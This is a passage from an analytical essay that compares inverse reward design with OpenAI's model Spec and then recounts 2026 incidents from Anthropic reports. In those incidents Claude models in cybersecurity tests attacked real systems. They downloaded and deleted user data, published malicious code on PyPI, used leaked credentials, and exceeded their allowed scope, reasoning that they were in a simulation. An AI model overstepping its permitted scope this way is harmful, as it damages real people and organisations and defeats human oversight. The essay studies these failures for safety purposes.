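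IRD and the Spec differ in what the agent may do with its conclusions. Suppose Alice tells an agent to delete all records older than 30 days, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that she has forgotten an audit for which she will need them. An IRD agent would keep the records if it expected a large enough loss from deleting them. Under the Spec, the agent should mention the audit and let Alice decide. If she repeats the instruction, the IRD agent weighs it as one more piece of evidence, whereas the agent under the Spec should treat it as her decision and comply unless some firmer rule forbids it. The Spec treats an instruction as both evidence of what a person wants and a decision she is entitled to make, while IRD models only what she wants.

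The Spec also has no formula like IRD's for how much an instruction reveals. How a model weighs the evidence depends on its training, and *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

Two of the changes concern side effects directly. Users can now override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, which previously only OpenAI could override. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may change little in practice. OpenAI has also told its models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even if a task looks like or is described as a simulation or test.

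### Instructions written for a different environment

Several incidents in 2026 show what can go wrong without such a rule. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

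In IRD's terms, which Anthropic doesn't use, the test's designers had written their instructions for a training environment without real companies in it, so the instructions contained no information about whether attacking a real company was acceptable. An IRD agent is told what the training environment was, so it can notice when it is in a different one. These models had to work out both which environment the designers had in mind and which one they were in.

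Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and had the same name as the fictional company. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

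Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. It published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

A model that weighed the evidence evenly would have changed its mind. If it started out 95 per cent confident that it was in a simulation, and then saw five independent clues, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, its confidence should fall to about 7 per cent. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system.

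*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue, and that the models were also reckless. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better inference about the environment would therefore have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5, whose behaviour resembles the gap Tang and colleagues found between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

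A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion, because the internet connection in that test was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier system cards, its reports on new models. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's running processes to search for a user's credentials. But pre-release tests had not shown how serious the problem was, so Anthropic added new ones, including an exercise that the model can solve only by leaving the permitted scope. In a replica of its incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus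 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true of the replica, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real internet.
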